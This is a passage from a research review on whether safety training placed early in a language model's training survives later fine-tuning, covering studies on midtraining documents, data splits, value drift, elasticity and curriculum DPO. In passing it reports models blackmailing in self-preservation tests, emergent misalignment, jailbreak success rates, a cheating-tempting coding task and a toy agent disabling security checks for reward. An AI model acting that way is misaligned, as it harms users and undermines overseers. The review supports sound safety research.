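Baines and colleagues also repeated the experiments of Li and colleagues, rebuilding the parts that were not public. For the cheese experiment they used six models instead of one and asked a stricter question. Documents about American culture could make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese conversations. The interesting claim is that the two together do more than the sum of their separate effects. With T as the strength of the value, they calculated

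interaction = [T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)]

If the documents raise the value by 10 points on their own and by 26 points when cheese conversations follow, the interaction is the difference, 16 points. The team found an interaction of that size for Llama and the pro-American documents. For Llama and affordability, it was indistinguishable from zero.

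Across six models and two values, six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were not significant. No model showed a strong effect for both values. The paper concludes that the effect is small and inconsistent at this scale. Each result came from one training run, compared with four in the original study, so some of the inconsistency may be noise. But the original result for Llama doesn't seem to hold for models in general.

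The email test results replicated much better. The models Li and colleagues released scored about as reported. In new training runs on Qwen2.5, the rate of harmful behavior was 6 percent with documents and 44 percent with demonstrations alone.

The team then replaced some of the demonstrations with ones that contradicted the spec. When 2 percent were replaced, the rate of harmful behavior in the Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents rose from 6 to 31 percent, while the rate in the model trained without them was 65 percent. When 20 percent were replaced, the rate in the model trained on the documents rose to 67 percent, as high as in a model with no added training. Qwen3 reached that point only when 80 percent of the demonstrations contradicted the spec.

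The original paper made this robustness look stronger. According to Baines and colleagues, the original curve for Qwen2.5 started at about 50 percent harmful behavior with no contrary data, although the same paper reports 5 percent for that condition elsewhere. The high starting point left the curve little room to rise.

### When early principles survive

These projects tested different kinds of later training, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Training on documents worked best when all later training supported them. In the email experiment, the demonstrations followed the same spec as the documents. In Anthropic's experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded the harmless behavior that the constitution describes.

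The amount of support from the other demonstrations may also explain why 2 percent of contrary data did less damage in the email test than in the shipping task. The remaining 98 percent of demonstrations in the email test agreed with the spec, so they probably reinforced the documents' effect. They were neutral in the shipping task, which probably left only the documents to counteract the contrary examples.

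Principles can fade even when later training doesn't conflict with them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 percent on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on similar content formatted as questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction data.

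The first model had seen 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the initial gap doesn't prove that documents are the better format. The loss is still notable because the shipping models retained their principles through 100 million tokens of general instruction data. Those models had been trained on far more text about their principles, followed by examples of a task where the principles applied. Either difference could explain the better retention.

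Reinforcement learning shows a similar split. When the reward doesn't depend on the principles, training doesn't reinforce acting on them. In the shipping task, both motives earned the same reward, and models that learned without written reasoning came to favor profit by a small majority whatever they had read. The documents' advantage may have shrunk less than the reported drop from 34 to 8 points, because the paper's table of all results gives 40 percent against 20 percent for what appears to be the same comparison after supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's negative result with stories about aligned AIs fits this pattern, since its reinforcement learning contained no safety training.

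How closely the documents match the test also matters. Li and colleagues wrote about self-preservation and tested self-preservation, so only the setting was new, and harmful behavior fell to 5 percent in one model. Kutasov and colleagues wrote about good character in general and ended with a blackmail rate of 19 percent. The models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the pattern fits the shipping results, where rules the model had only read about influenced it much less than rules it had practiced.

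A developer may have trouble noticing when the principles have stopped guiding a model's behavior. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed less, and took this as a sign that the models had absorbed the content. But the shipping model could still recite the Charter after it had largely stopped following it. The Claude models differed mainly in the documents they were trained on, so knowledge and behavior improved together, whereas in the shipping task, later examples changed the model's behavior without changing its knowledge. Quizzing a model on its principles is therefore a reasonable check just after midtraining but a poor one at the end of the run.

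Anthropic has become more cautious about how broadly such training affects behavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training frequently fails to generalize well, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often affected only a narrow range of situations. He wants methods that inspect a model's internal activations to help predict the effects of a given kind of training before the company relies on it.

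## Dividing a fixed amount of data between pretraining and post-training

In most of the language model experiments so far, the model that started on safety data earlier was also trained on more of it. Feng and colleagues removed that confound by fixing the total amount of data and varying only how it was split between pretraining and post-training. Their data cover music, chemistry and following instructions, not safety, so the experiment tests how well skills in general survive later training, and refusals may behave differently.

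### Three stages and two measurements

Feng and colleagues pretrained models on web text. They then post-trained each model on a smaller set of target data, usually text about music, and finally fine-tuned it, as a customer might, on unrelated text, usually about chemistry. Most of the models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on 8.7 billion tokens of web text. A few had 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on about 20 billion tokens.

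Here the immediate loss is the error on unseen music text right after post-training, and the retained loss is the error after the chemistry stage.

In the first experiment, the team mixed 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the music data into pretraining. Every model then trained on the full music set in post-training until it stopped improving. *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), an honors thesis on the same experiments, plots the music losses on a scale from about 1.4 to 2.2. At a loss of 1.4, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 25 percent, and at 2.2 it gives 11 percent.

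As the early share rose, the immediate loss barely changed, but the retained loss fell steadily. A developer who tested these models before release would have seen no reason to prefer one over another.

The early models had still seen slightly more music, since they had up to one extra pass through the data on top of the repeated passes that every model made in post-training.

### The same total, divided differently

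The second experiment removed this difference by training each model on every music token exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training. With 300 million music tokens, the five divisions were as follows.

| Early share | Music tokens in pretraining | Music tokens in post-training | Music as a share of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 300 million | 0% |
| 25% | 75 million | 225 million | 0.9% |
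| 50% | 150 million | 150 million | 1.7% |
| 75% | 225 million | 75 million | 2.5% |
| 100% | 300 million | None | 3.3% |

This time the losses ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4. Moving music into pretraining raised the immediate loss, because less was left for the music stage. But it lowered the retained loss, and the same happened with 30 million and 150 million music tokens. So the model that looked best at release was not the best after a customer adapted it. Recency can't explain this, because it would favor the models trained on music last.

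Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to split the data between pretraining and post-training. That is right for a developer who cares about performance both before and after fine-tuning, but less clear for one who cares only about retention. They describe the retained loss as improving consistently as the share of data used in pretraining rises, in which case putting all the data there would retain the most.

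Feng's earlier progress report, *Resistance to Forgetting*, used web text instead of chemistry as the final stage and found that an even split usually gave the best performance right after post-training. Putting all the music data into pretraining protected well against forgetting but left the model worse at music. The two accounts differ on the best split for immediate performance, but both found that early exposure protects against forgetting.

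Keeping the total amount of music data fixed did not completely isolate the effect of timing, because music made up at most 3.3 percent of the text in pretraining but all of it in post-training. The benefit might come from learning about music alongside other subjects rather than from learning about it earlier. The team also spread the early music data over the whole of pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether data in the first tenth of pretraining matters more than data in the last tenth.

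### Other data and larger models

Fine-tuning more aggressively helps a model learn more of a customer's task but also makes it forget more of its earlier training. To check that the benefit of early exposure didn't depend on one choice of settings, Feng and colleagues varied the learning rates and other settings of the later stages. They then compared the best retained loss possible with each kind of pretraining at a given level of performance on the customer's task.

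At 135 million parameters, early exposure improved this trade-off in all four combinations tested, two with music as the target and two with instruction following. At 1 billion parameters, it helped again for music. For instruction following, it made no noticeable difference to how much of the skill survived, but the models kept more of their general language ability.

The team then tried Tülu 3, a newer set of instruction data, on the larger model, and early exposure helped again. Tülu 3 is the closest the project comes to safety training, since it includes some safety examples along with chat, math and code. But the team measured the average loss on the whole set, not whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

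A final test used OLMo 2, a public model with 7 billion parameters. The team couldn't change its pretraining, so they used the base model's loss on each of 50,000 instruction examples to estimate how familiar that example already was. After further training on chemistry, the finished assistant had forgotten unfamiliar examples about four times as much as familiar ones, even when it had initially performed equally well on both. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the other results.

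### Why early learning might suffer less interference

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a network simple enough to analyze with equations. It has two layers and multiplies its input x by two matrices, so its output is W₁W₂x. In this model, a feature is a direction in the data, and each task requires a certain strength for each feature. There are three kinds:

- **Invariant features** require the same strength in all three stages, like basic grammar.
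- **Inconsistent features** matter in every stage, but post-training requires a different strength.
- **Specialized features** matter only for the post-training data. Inputs from the other two stages never activate them.

Suppose an inconsistent feature should have strength 1 for web text and the customer's data, but 3 for music. A specialized feature has strength 15 for music and 0 elsewhere.

1. **Pretraining.** A network of this kind learns strong features first, and training may end before it gets to the weak ones. With web text alone, it learns the inconsistent feature and never learns the specialized one. If a tenth of the data is music, the specialized feature has an average strength of 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. The inconsistent one has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so the network learns the specialized feature first.
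2. **Post-training.** Each update changes a feature in proportion to its current strength, so a feature at zero stays at zero. The network without early exposure can get better at music only by moving the inconsistent feature from 1 to 3. The other network can use its specialized feature.
3. **Later fine-tuning.** The customer's data move the inconsistent feature back from 3 to 1, which adds (3 − 1)² = 4 to the first network's squared error on music. The same data never activate the specialized feature, so the second network forgets nothing.

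The account also predicts that post-training should do less damage to general language ability after early exposure, and the experiments bear this out.

The formal proof is flawed, though, because it assumes that the specialized feature's strength is less than half the change in the inconsistent feature, which in this example means less than 1. No amount of mixing could then make the specialized feature the stronger of the two, as the first step requires. The assumption seems to be there only to control a small error term, so the proof can probably be corrected. Real networks can also form new features during fine-tuning, and Feng presents the theory as an illustration of a mechanism, not a proof about modern language models.

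### Replay and dropout

Feng and colleagues also tested two ways to protect a skill without changing pretraining. Replay mixes a little of the web text from pretraining into post-training, in this case 1 percent. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step, so the skill can't depend too heavily on any one part.

In the small models, both helped the music skill survive later fine-tuning and added to the benefit of early exposure. On their own, they helped less than early exposure did.

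The effects of dropout and replay differed more in the larger model. Dropout still helped the model retain the skill but often damaged its general language ability, perhaps because the team hadn't tuned the dropout rate enough. Replay protected general ability but hardly affected how much of the skill the model retained, even when web text made up 10 percent of post-training. Combining early exposure with both methods gave the best retention, but general ability still declined.

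Datology AI, a company that works on training data, also found that replay could not replace early exposure. It mixed chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs into pretraining at 1 to 5 percent of the data, then fine-tuned on the same subject. Early exposure led to lower loss on the subject at every replay setting. Datology measured performance right after fine-tuning, whereas Feng and colleagues added another training stage to see what the model retained.

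### Long pretraining can make a model fragile

Feng and colleagues trained their small models on about 64 tokens per parameter and their larger ones on about 19. Developers now often train on far more tokens per parameter, which may change how much survives.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token copy did about 3 percent worse at following instructions and about 2 percent worse on a science test than the 2.3-trillion-token copy. On the team's general benchmarks, it fell to the level of a copy with half as much pretraining. The team calls this catastrophic overtraining.

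The saved copies also differed in their learning rates, which fell as pretraining went on. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and lowered the rate to zero in every run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. The gains from further pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity only at first.

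Overtraining did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may overtrain only at higher token counts, or not at all in practice.

Two replies from 2026 suggest that the amount of text is only part of the explanation. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage to a pretrained model as

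increase in loss ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage, and doubling the curvature doubles it. A model in a sharp valley, where the loss rises steeply on either side, therefore forgets more than one in a flat valley, even if both started out equally good.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace this sharpness to the falling learning rate in pretraining. They also found that among models with the same fine-tuning loss, those fine-tuned at a higher learning rate had forgotten more.

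If sharpness is the cause, developers may not have to shorten pretraining. Watts and colleagues used an optimizer that favors flat regions of the loss by checking the loss at slightly perturbed weights. When a 60-million-parameter model pretrained with this optimizer learned to write code, its loss on web text rose by 0.1 instead of 0.5. Using the optimizer only in the last tenth of pretraining kept much of the benefit. They also used it on a 1-billion-parameter model during 50 billion tokens of midtraining, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. That model forgot 31 percent less when fine-tuned on math problems, but no less when fine-tuned on music.

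Simpler changes to pretraining may also help. *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano et al., 2026) reports that models pretrained without learning rate decay end up in flatter regions of the loss landscape and are easier to adapt, including models with very long pretraining. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that stronger weight decay during pretraining, which pulls the weights toward zero, improves performance after fine-tuning. In both cases, the pretraining settings that produce the best base model may not produce the best model after fine-tuning.

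These studies measured general abilities and fine-tuning performance, not refusals or values. If safety behavior learned in pretraining is as fragile as other abilities, a long training run could weaken the protection that Feng and colleagues found. The result for flat valleys suggests that a developer could reduce this risk near the end of pretraining, without changing when it introduces the safety data.

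### Whether the result carries over to safety

According to the theory, early exposure protects a skill if it relies on features that later training does not change. Music and chemistry may rely on separate enough features for this to work. Refusing a request is harder to separate from ordinary assistance, because nearly every customer's data teach the model to do what the user asks. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on 100 harmless instruction examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to 67 percent in a model trained with preference optimization to refuse them. That model had no special early exposure, so the result shows how strong the interference can be but not whether early safety data would prevent it.

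Feng acknowledges that early exposure might work differently when the later data closely resemble the earlier data or conflict with them. Both situations are likely in safety training. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, a few conflicting examples overrode most of what the model had learned in midtraining.

A small change in loss can also accompany a large change in behavior. Suppose a refusal is 50 tokens long and the first token determines whether the model refuses. If the probability of that token falls from 99 to 30 percent and the others stay the same, the average loss rises by only about 0.024, but the model now refuses less than a third of the time. Feng and colleagues used loss because models this small answer test questions little better than chance, but a safety experiment would need to count refusals.

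The best evidence that the result carries over comes from Minder and colleagues. After training on chemistry, their models with early reflections kept their lead on tests of values, but not in resisting harmful requests. The team also varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60 percent. The models with early reflections led on the tests of values at every share, and adding safety examples barely changed those scores. The safety examples did make jailbreaks less successful, but raising their share above 5 percent helped little more.

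This suggests that developers may need both early text to shape broad values and post-training to teach the model to resist specific attacks. Replaying safety examples during the chemistry training also restored both values and resistance to jailbreaks in all the models, but developers can do this only in training they control. If a customer will fine-tune the model, the protection has to be in place beforehand.

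Li and colleagues compared training on safety judgments in both pretraining and post-training with training on them in post-training alone, but they did not keep the total amount of training on these judgments equal. An experiment closer to Feng and colleagues' would divide a fixed set of refusals between the two stages in several proportions, fine-tune every model on harmless data, and count how many dangerous requests each model still refuses.

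## Which stage of post-training sets a model's values

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning and continues with preference optimization, and developers can add safety data to either stage. If the first stage fixes a model's values, safety data in the second may have little effect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this by questioning models repeatedly during both stages.

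### Measuring a change in values

The team fine-tuned four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They trained one copy of each model on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and another on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses. Developers use both datasets to make models follow instructions, not to teach them values.

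At regular points in training, each model answered 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. For example, answering yes to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counted as opposing immigration. For each topic, the team averaged these probabilities over five answers to every question, which gave three numbers that add up to 1.

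They then defined two measures. Let v(s) be the average probability of stance s on a topic:

drift magnitude = v(s) at the end of a stage − v(s) at its start

drift time = steps until v(s) comes close to its extreme / total steps in the stage

The extreme is the highest or lowest value that v(s) reaches during the stage, and "close" means within its 95 percent confidence interval.

When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, its probability of answering neutrally on immigration rose by 38 percentage points (a drift magnitude of 0.38) and came close to its peak after 9 percent of fine-tuning (a drift time of 0.09). The run had about 6,000 steps and the team saved the model every 500, so they could not have seen the change much earlier. The learning rate was also near its maximum then and fell afterward. An early shift is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that models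 pick up values faster than other things.

The direction of the shift depended on the data. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's neutral answers on immigration by only 1 point and its supportive answers by 15. This matches the datasets, where 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent were refusals, which Bhatia and colleagues trace to GPT-3.5, the chatbot in those conversations. So some of the values the new models learned in fine-tuning came from an older model's training.

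### Preference pairs that differ in values

The team next trained the fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They compared three algorithms:

- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning. The model tries to score well with a reward model and pays a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used.
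- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** needs no reward model. It makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model called the reference.
- **Simple preference optimization (SimPO)** has no reference model. It mostly stops pushing once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage caused little or no change in values, which somewhat overstates their results. On abortion, immigration and climate change, most drift magnitudes were 0.13 or less, but support for climate action rose by 0.27 with SimPO and 0.20 with PPO.

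The preference data helps explain why the changes were mostly small. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same stance and differed in things like tone or length. Training on such pairs does little to change a model's values, whatever the algorithm.

The team tested this explanation by building pairs that did differ in values. For 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one response that supported a position and one that opposed it. The team then trained some models with the supportive responses as the preferred ones and others with the opposing responses. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

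| Algorithm | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Preference optimization with DPO can clearly override the stances a model learned in fine-tuning. On abortion, the model went from almost never expressing opposition to nearly always expressing it. The paper's claim that DPO moves a model only partway toward a stance it rarely took before fits the immigration result, but not the abortion result.

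The comparison between algorithms is less reliable. Following common practice, the team used a learning rate 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO, which may explain part of DPO's larger effect. PPO's penalty does seem to limit shifts in values, because weakening it allowed larger ones. However, an appendix reports large shifts with PPO in models fine-tuned on Alpaca, including a rise of 0.37 in opposition to immigration. The same appendix lists identical drift magnitudes for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

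### Why the first values lasted

The stances models learned in fine-tuning survived ordinary preference optimization mainly because the preference pairs gave little training signal against them, so their survival is weak evidence for path dependence. A direct test would put models with different training histories through the same final stage, as in Mutlu's experiment.

The choice of algorithm can create path dependence, though, because a penalty like PPO's preserves whatever fine-tuning produced. A developer who trusts the fine-tuning stage might want a strong penalty. One who hopes to correct its mistakes should use a weaker penalty and preference pairs whose responses differ in the relevant values.

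*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a similar pattern in commercial models. The researchers applied Gemini's supervised fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning, to the pretrained base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the released versions on alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, a coding task that tempts models to cheat, and 50,000 prompts from real users. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution that it may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

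As with the ordinary preference pairs, the later training did not change these behaviors much, but this doesn't show that it couldn't have. It is also unclear what in the fine-tuning data matters. In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind reports that removing examples of unwanted behavior from that data often works surprisingly poorly.

*Value Drifts* also leaves some safety questions open. The team measured opinions on political and social questions, which may respond to training differently from refusals of dangerous requests. They did not fine-tune the final models on anything else, so the results don't show how long the values last under further training. Because they started from base models that were already pretrained, they could not tell how much pretraining had contributed.

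### The claim that models revert to pretraining

According to the elasticity hypothesis, pretraining matters more than these experiments suggest. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an argument based on data compression. It argues that alignment training is fragile because further fine-tuning tends to return a model to the behavior it learned in pretraining. The paper won a best paper award at a major language-processing conference in 2025.

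A program can use a language model's predictions to compress text. It needs about −log₂ p bits to store a token that the model gave probability p. This is the usual training loss in different units, so better prediction means better compression. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, so datasets compete for its capacity.

Ji and colleagues consider a huge pretraining dataset D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂, and an even smaller amount of new data. They prove, under certain assumptions about the data, that adding new data makes the model worse at compressing both older datasets, and that the damage is roughly inversely proportional to their size:

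|D₁| × damage to D₁ ≈ |D₂| × damage to D₂

If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, the damage to the alignment dataset is about 10,000 times as great as the damage to the pretraining dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

The theorem assumes that the model trains on all the data together, so its result depends on how much there is of each kind, not on the order of training. If it holds for real training, it favors putting safety data in pretraining only because there is room for much more of it there. The theorem also shows only that a model loses more of its alignment training than of its pretraining, not that its behavior moves back toward pretraining.

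### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, which they call resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained state is harder than moving it back. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected each version's answers to new prompts. Then they trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. The latter gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets.

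Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different text, and some text is easier to predict. If the earlier versions gave more predictable answers, training backward would have a lower loss even without a pull toward pretraining.

The second prediction, rebound, is that a more thoroughly aligned model loses its alignment faster. The team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe responses started out safer, but their safety dropped faster and ended up lower. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

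The unsafe responses were the opposite of the safe ones, so the models may just have been learning the new data. A very safe model gives unsafe responses a low probability, so its prediction errors and first updates are large. This could explain why safety dropped quickly at first, but not why the models that started out safest ended up less safe than the others. Springer and colleagues' work on overtraining suggests another explanation for the effect of longer pretraining, which is that it can make a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

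*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples. It argues that the examples on which an aligned model's predictions are furthest from the training target do the most to restore its behavior from before alignment.

### Rebound without a pull toward pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without assuming a special attraction to pretraining. Let S be the probability that a model gives an aligned response. In the simplest version of their theory, a small step of supervised fine-tuning changes S in proportion to

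S(1 − S) [D − S C₊ + (1 − S) C₋]

D is the push from the new training data. C₊ measures how repetitive the model's aligned responses are, and C₋ does the same for its misaligned ones. C₊ and C₋ are each the sum of the squared probabilities of the individual responses of that kind. For example, C₊ is 1 if a model always refuses with the same sentence, and 0.1 if it is equally likely to give any of ten refusals.

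The last two terms in the brackets are the rebound. If S is 0.9 and C₋ is 0.1, the rebound is −0.89 for the model with one refusal and −0.08 for the model with ten, so the first is much easier to push back. If S is 0.1 and both kinds of response are varied, the rebound is +0.08, which pushes the model toward alignment. The formula depends on the model's current behavior and has no term for pretraining.

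Experiments with models of 2 to 8 billion parameters mostly fit this account. Models that had learned to misbehave also returned quickly to normal when the team trained them on harmless data. That result alone can't rule out a pull toward pretraining, since the models rarely misbehaved originally. In a more specific test, the team trained models on four sets of safety examples, ranging from a fixed template to responses in many styles. Among models that started out equally safe, those trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later data was ordinary instructions.

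Huang and colleagues also found that earlier training had lasting effects that safety scores didn't show. They made models safe, trained them on unsafe data until their safety scores were back near the starting level, and then repeated the safety training. The longer the first round of safety training had been, the faster the models became safe again. An ordinary safety test would miss this path dependence, which is similar to that of the speech recognition models that relearned a lost language faster. A pull toward pretraining alone doesn't explain it. Path dependence can also do harm, because a model that has recovered from misaligned training can quickly become misaligned again.

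The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and the team tested its predictions without measuring the two forces directly. Still, the theory gives developers a reason to vary their safety examples.

Another concern is that a capable model might act to preserve the values it learned early, which would make the order of training more important. *Alignment Pretraining* tested a simpler question, whether early values withstand later training, by fine-tuning four models on narrow sets of bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Such training can make a model misbehave in many unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This happened to all four models, including the one trained on text about aligned AIs throughout pretraining. Early values gave no meaningful protection, much as midtraining on the Charter gave little protection against a few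 conflicting examples in the shipping task.

### Easy preference pairs first

The order of examples within a single stage may matter too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether DPO makes models safer when training starts with the easy preference pairs.

Kumar and colleagues began by cleaning two public datasets, one of which was HH-RLHF. In 87 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs, the rejected response was safe, which supports Bhatia and colleagues' explanation of why such data hardly change a model's values. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs in the two datasets had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. Kumar and colleagues used these pairs to train three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, after the models' built-in refusals had been removed.

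To measure difficulty, they had each model answer the prompt before any safety training and compared its answer with the two responses in the pair:

margin = similarity to the safe response − similarity to the unsafe response

A high margin means the model already tends to answer safely, so the pair is easy. The simplest curriculum orders the pairs from highest margin to lowest in each pass. Another, competence sampling, draws pairs at random from a pool that starts with the easiest and grows. After a fraction f of the training steps, the pool contains roughly the easiest √f of the pairs, so it holds about half of them a quarter of the way through.

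Some of the methods also divide training into three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest, and update the reference model between stages. For a prompt with safe response y₊ and unsafe response y₋, DPO computes

h = β [log(π(y₊) / π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π_ref(y₋))]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference and β is a constant. The strength of the update is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^h). It is 0.5 when h is 0 and about 0.05 when h is 3, so the model learns less from a pair as it gets better at it. Making the current model the new reference resets h to 0, and training pushes at full strength again.

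The table gives averages over the three models, each trained three times. The harmful prompts came from three public test sets. The two jailbreaks were GCG suffixes and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first 20 tokens of a harmful reply and lets the model continue.

| Order of pairs | Reference model | Harmful responses to harmful prompts | Success of two jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
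| Random | Fixed | 23.5% | 34.6% |
| Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% | 29.9% |
| Competence sampling | Fixed | 13.9% | 23.9% |
| Three stages, random within each | Updated | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Three stages, competence sampling within each | Updated | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The full method, in the last row, was the safest in every combination of model and test. Over a wider set of five jailbreaks, it lowered the average success rate from 37.4 to 20.9 percent. The models did not become noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. They refused at most 1.6 percent of these with random order and 1.1 percent with the full method. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.9 to 3 points.

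A developer who tested only on held-out preference pairs would have missed most of the benefit, because the Llama model's accuracy at telling the safe response from the unsafe one rose only from 88.9 to 90.0 percent. The new method's advantage was largest on kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. It also made unsafe text less likely well beyond the start of a reply, which probably explains why prefilling attacks worked less often.

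Order explains only part of this improvement. The cleanest test of its effect compares random order with a fixed easy-to-hard order, since both use every pair equally often. Switching to the fixed order accounts for about 4 of the 14 percentage points gained on harmful prompts. Competence sampling also changes how often each pair is used. If the program draws evenly from the growing pool, the easiest pairs come up about twice as often as they would with ordinary sampling, and the hardest tenth only about a tenth as often. Some of the gain may come from nearly leaving out the hardest pairs.

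Updating the reference has a similar problem, because each reset restores the pressure on the model. Kumar and colleagues did not test updated references with pairs in completely random order, which would have separated this effect from the effect of ordering pairs by difficulty. They also did not test ordering pairs from hard to easy. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from grouping similar pairs, not from starting with the easy ones.

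The full method cut harmful responses by 24.8 percentage points in the Qwen model but by only about 8 in the other two. When the team started from the original models, with their refusals intact, there was little left to improve. The largest gain from that starting point was on one set of prompts for the Llama model, where harmful responses fell from 6.7 to 3.8 percent in a single run.

Kumar and colleagues tested all their models right after safety training, so it is unclear whether the advantage would persist after further fine-tuning. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which models were less safe when task training came after safety training than when it came before, as expected if more recent training has more influence.

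## Safety training before, during or after reinforcement learning on tasks

Many language models now go through a long stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as math problems, programming and web searches. The reward in this stage usually depends on whether the model completed the task, not on whether it behaved safely along the way. Developers can do safety training before, during or after this stage.

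### Why the order shouldn't matter in theory

Suppose reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty like the one Ziegler and colleagues adjusted automatically, but with a fixed strength b. Training then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − b KL(π, π_ref)

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x and π_ref is the reference, here the starting model. The best possible policy has a known form:

π_r(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / b)

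The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the developer now makes π_r the new reference and trains it on a safety score g with the same penalty. The result is

π(y|x) ∝ π_r(y|x) exp(g(x, y) / b) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) + g(x, y)) / b)

Training on the safety objective g first and the task reward r second gives the same final policy as the reverse order, because the final policy depends only on the sum r + g. Training on that sum in a single stage also gives the same policy.

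The result holds only if each stage runs until it reaches its best policy and the second stage measures distance from the model that the first stage produced. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, the first stage has no effect on the second stage's best policy. The penalty must also be this particular form of KL divergence, because other measures of distance don't turn a sum of scores into a product of probabilities.

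### Why it can matter in practice

Suppose an agent has to speed up a website. It can switch off the security checks, improve the code, or do nothing, and before training it is equally likely to do each. The table shows the best policy after each kind of training when b is 0.25.

| Response | Reward | Safety score | After reward training only | After safety training only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
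| Switch off the checks | 2 | −2 | 98.2% | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| Improve the code | 1 | 0 | 1.8% | 50.0% | 96.5% |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 50.0% | 1.8% |

Both orders end in the last column, but the agents are very different when the second stage of training begins. At that point, an agent trained on reward first improves the code in only 1.8 percent of its attempts, while one trained on safety first does so in half.

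This matters for on-policy methods, in which the model learns only from its own recent attempts. A common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest of its group:

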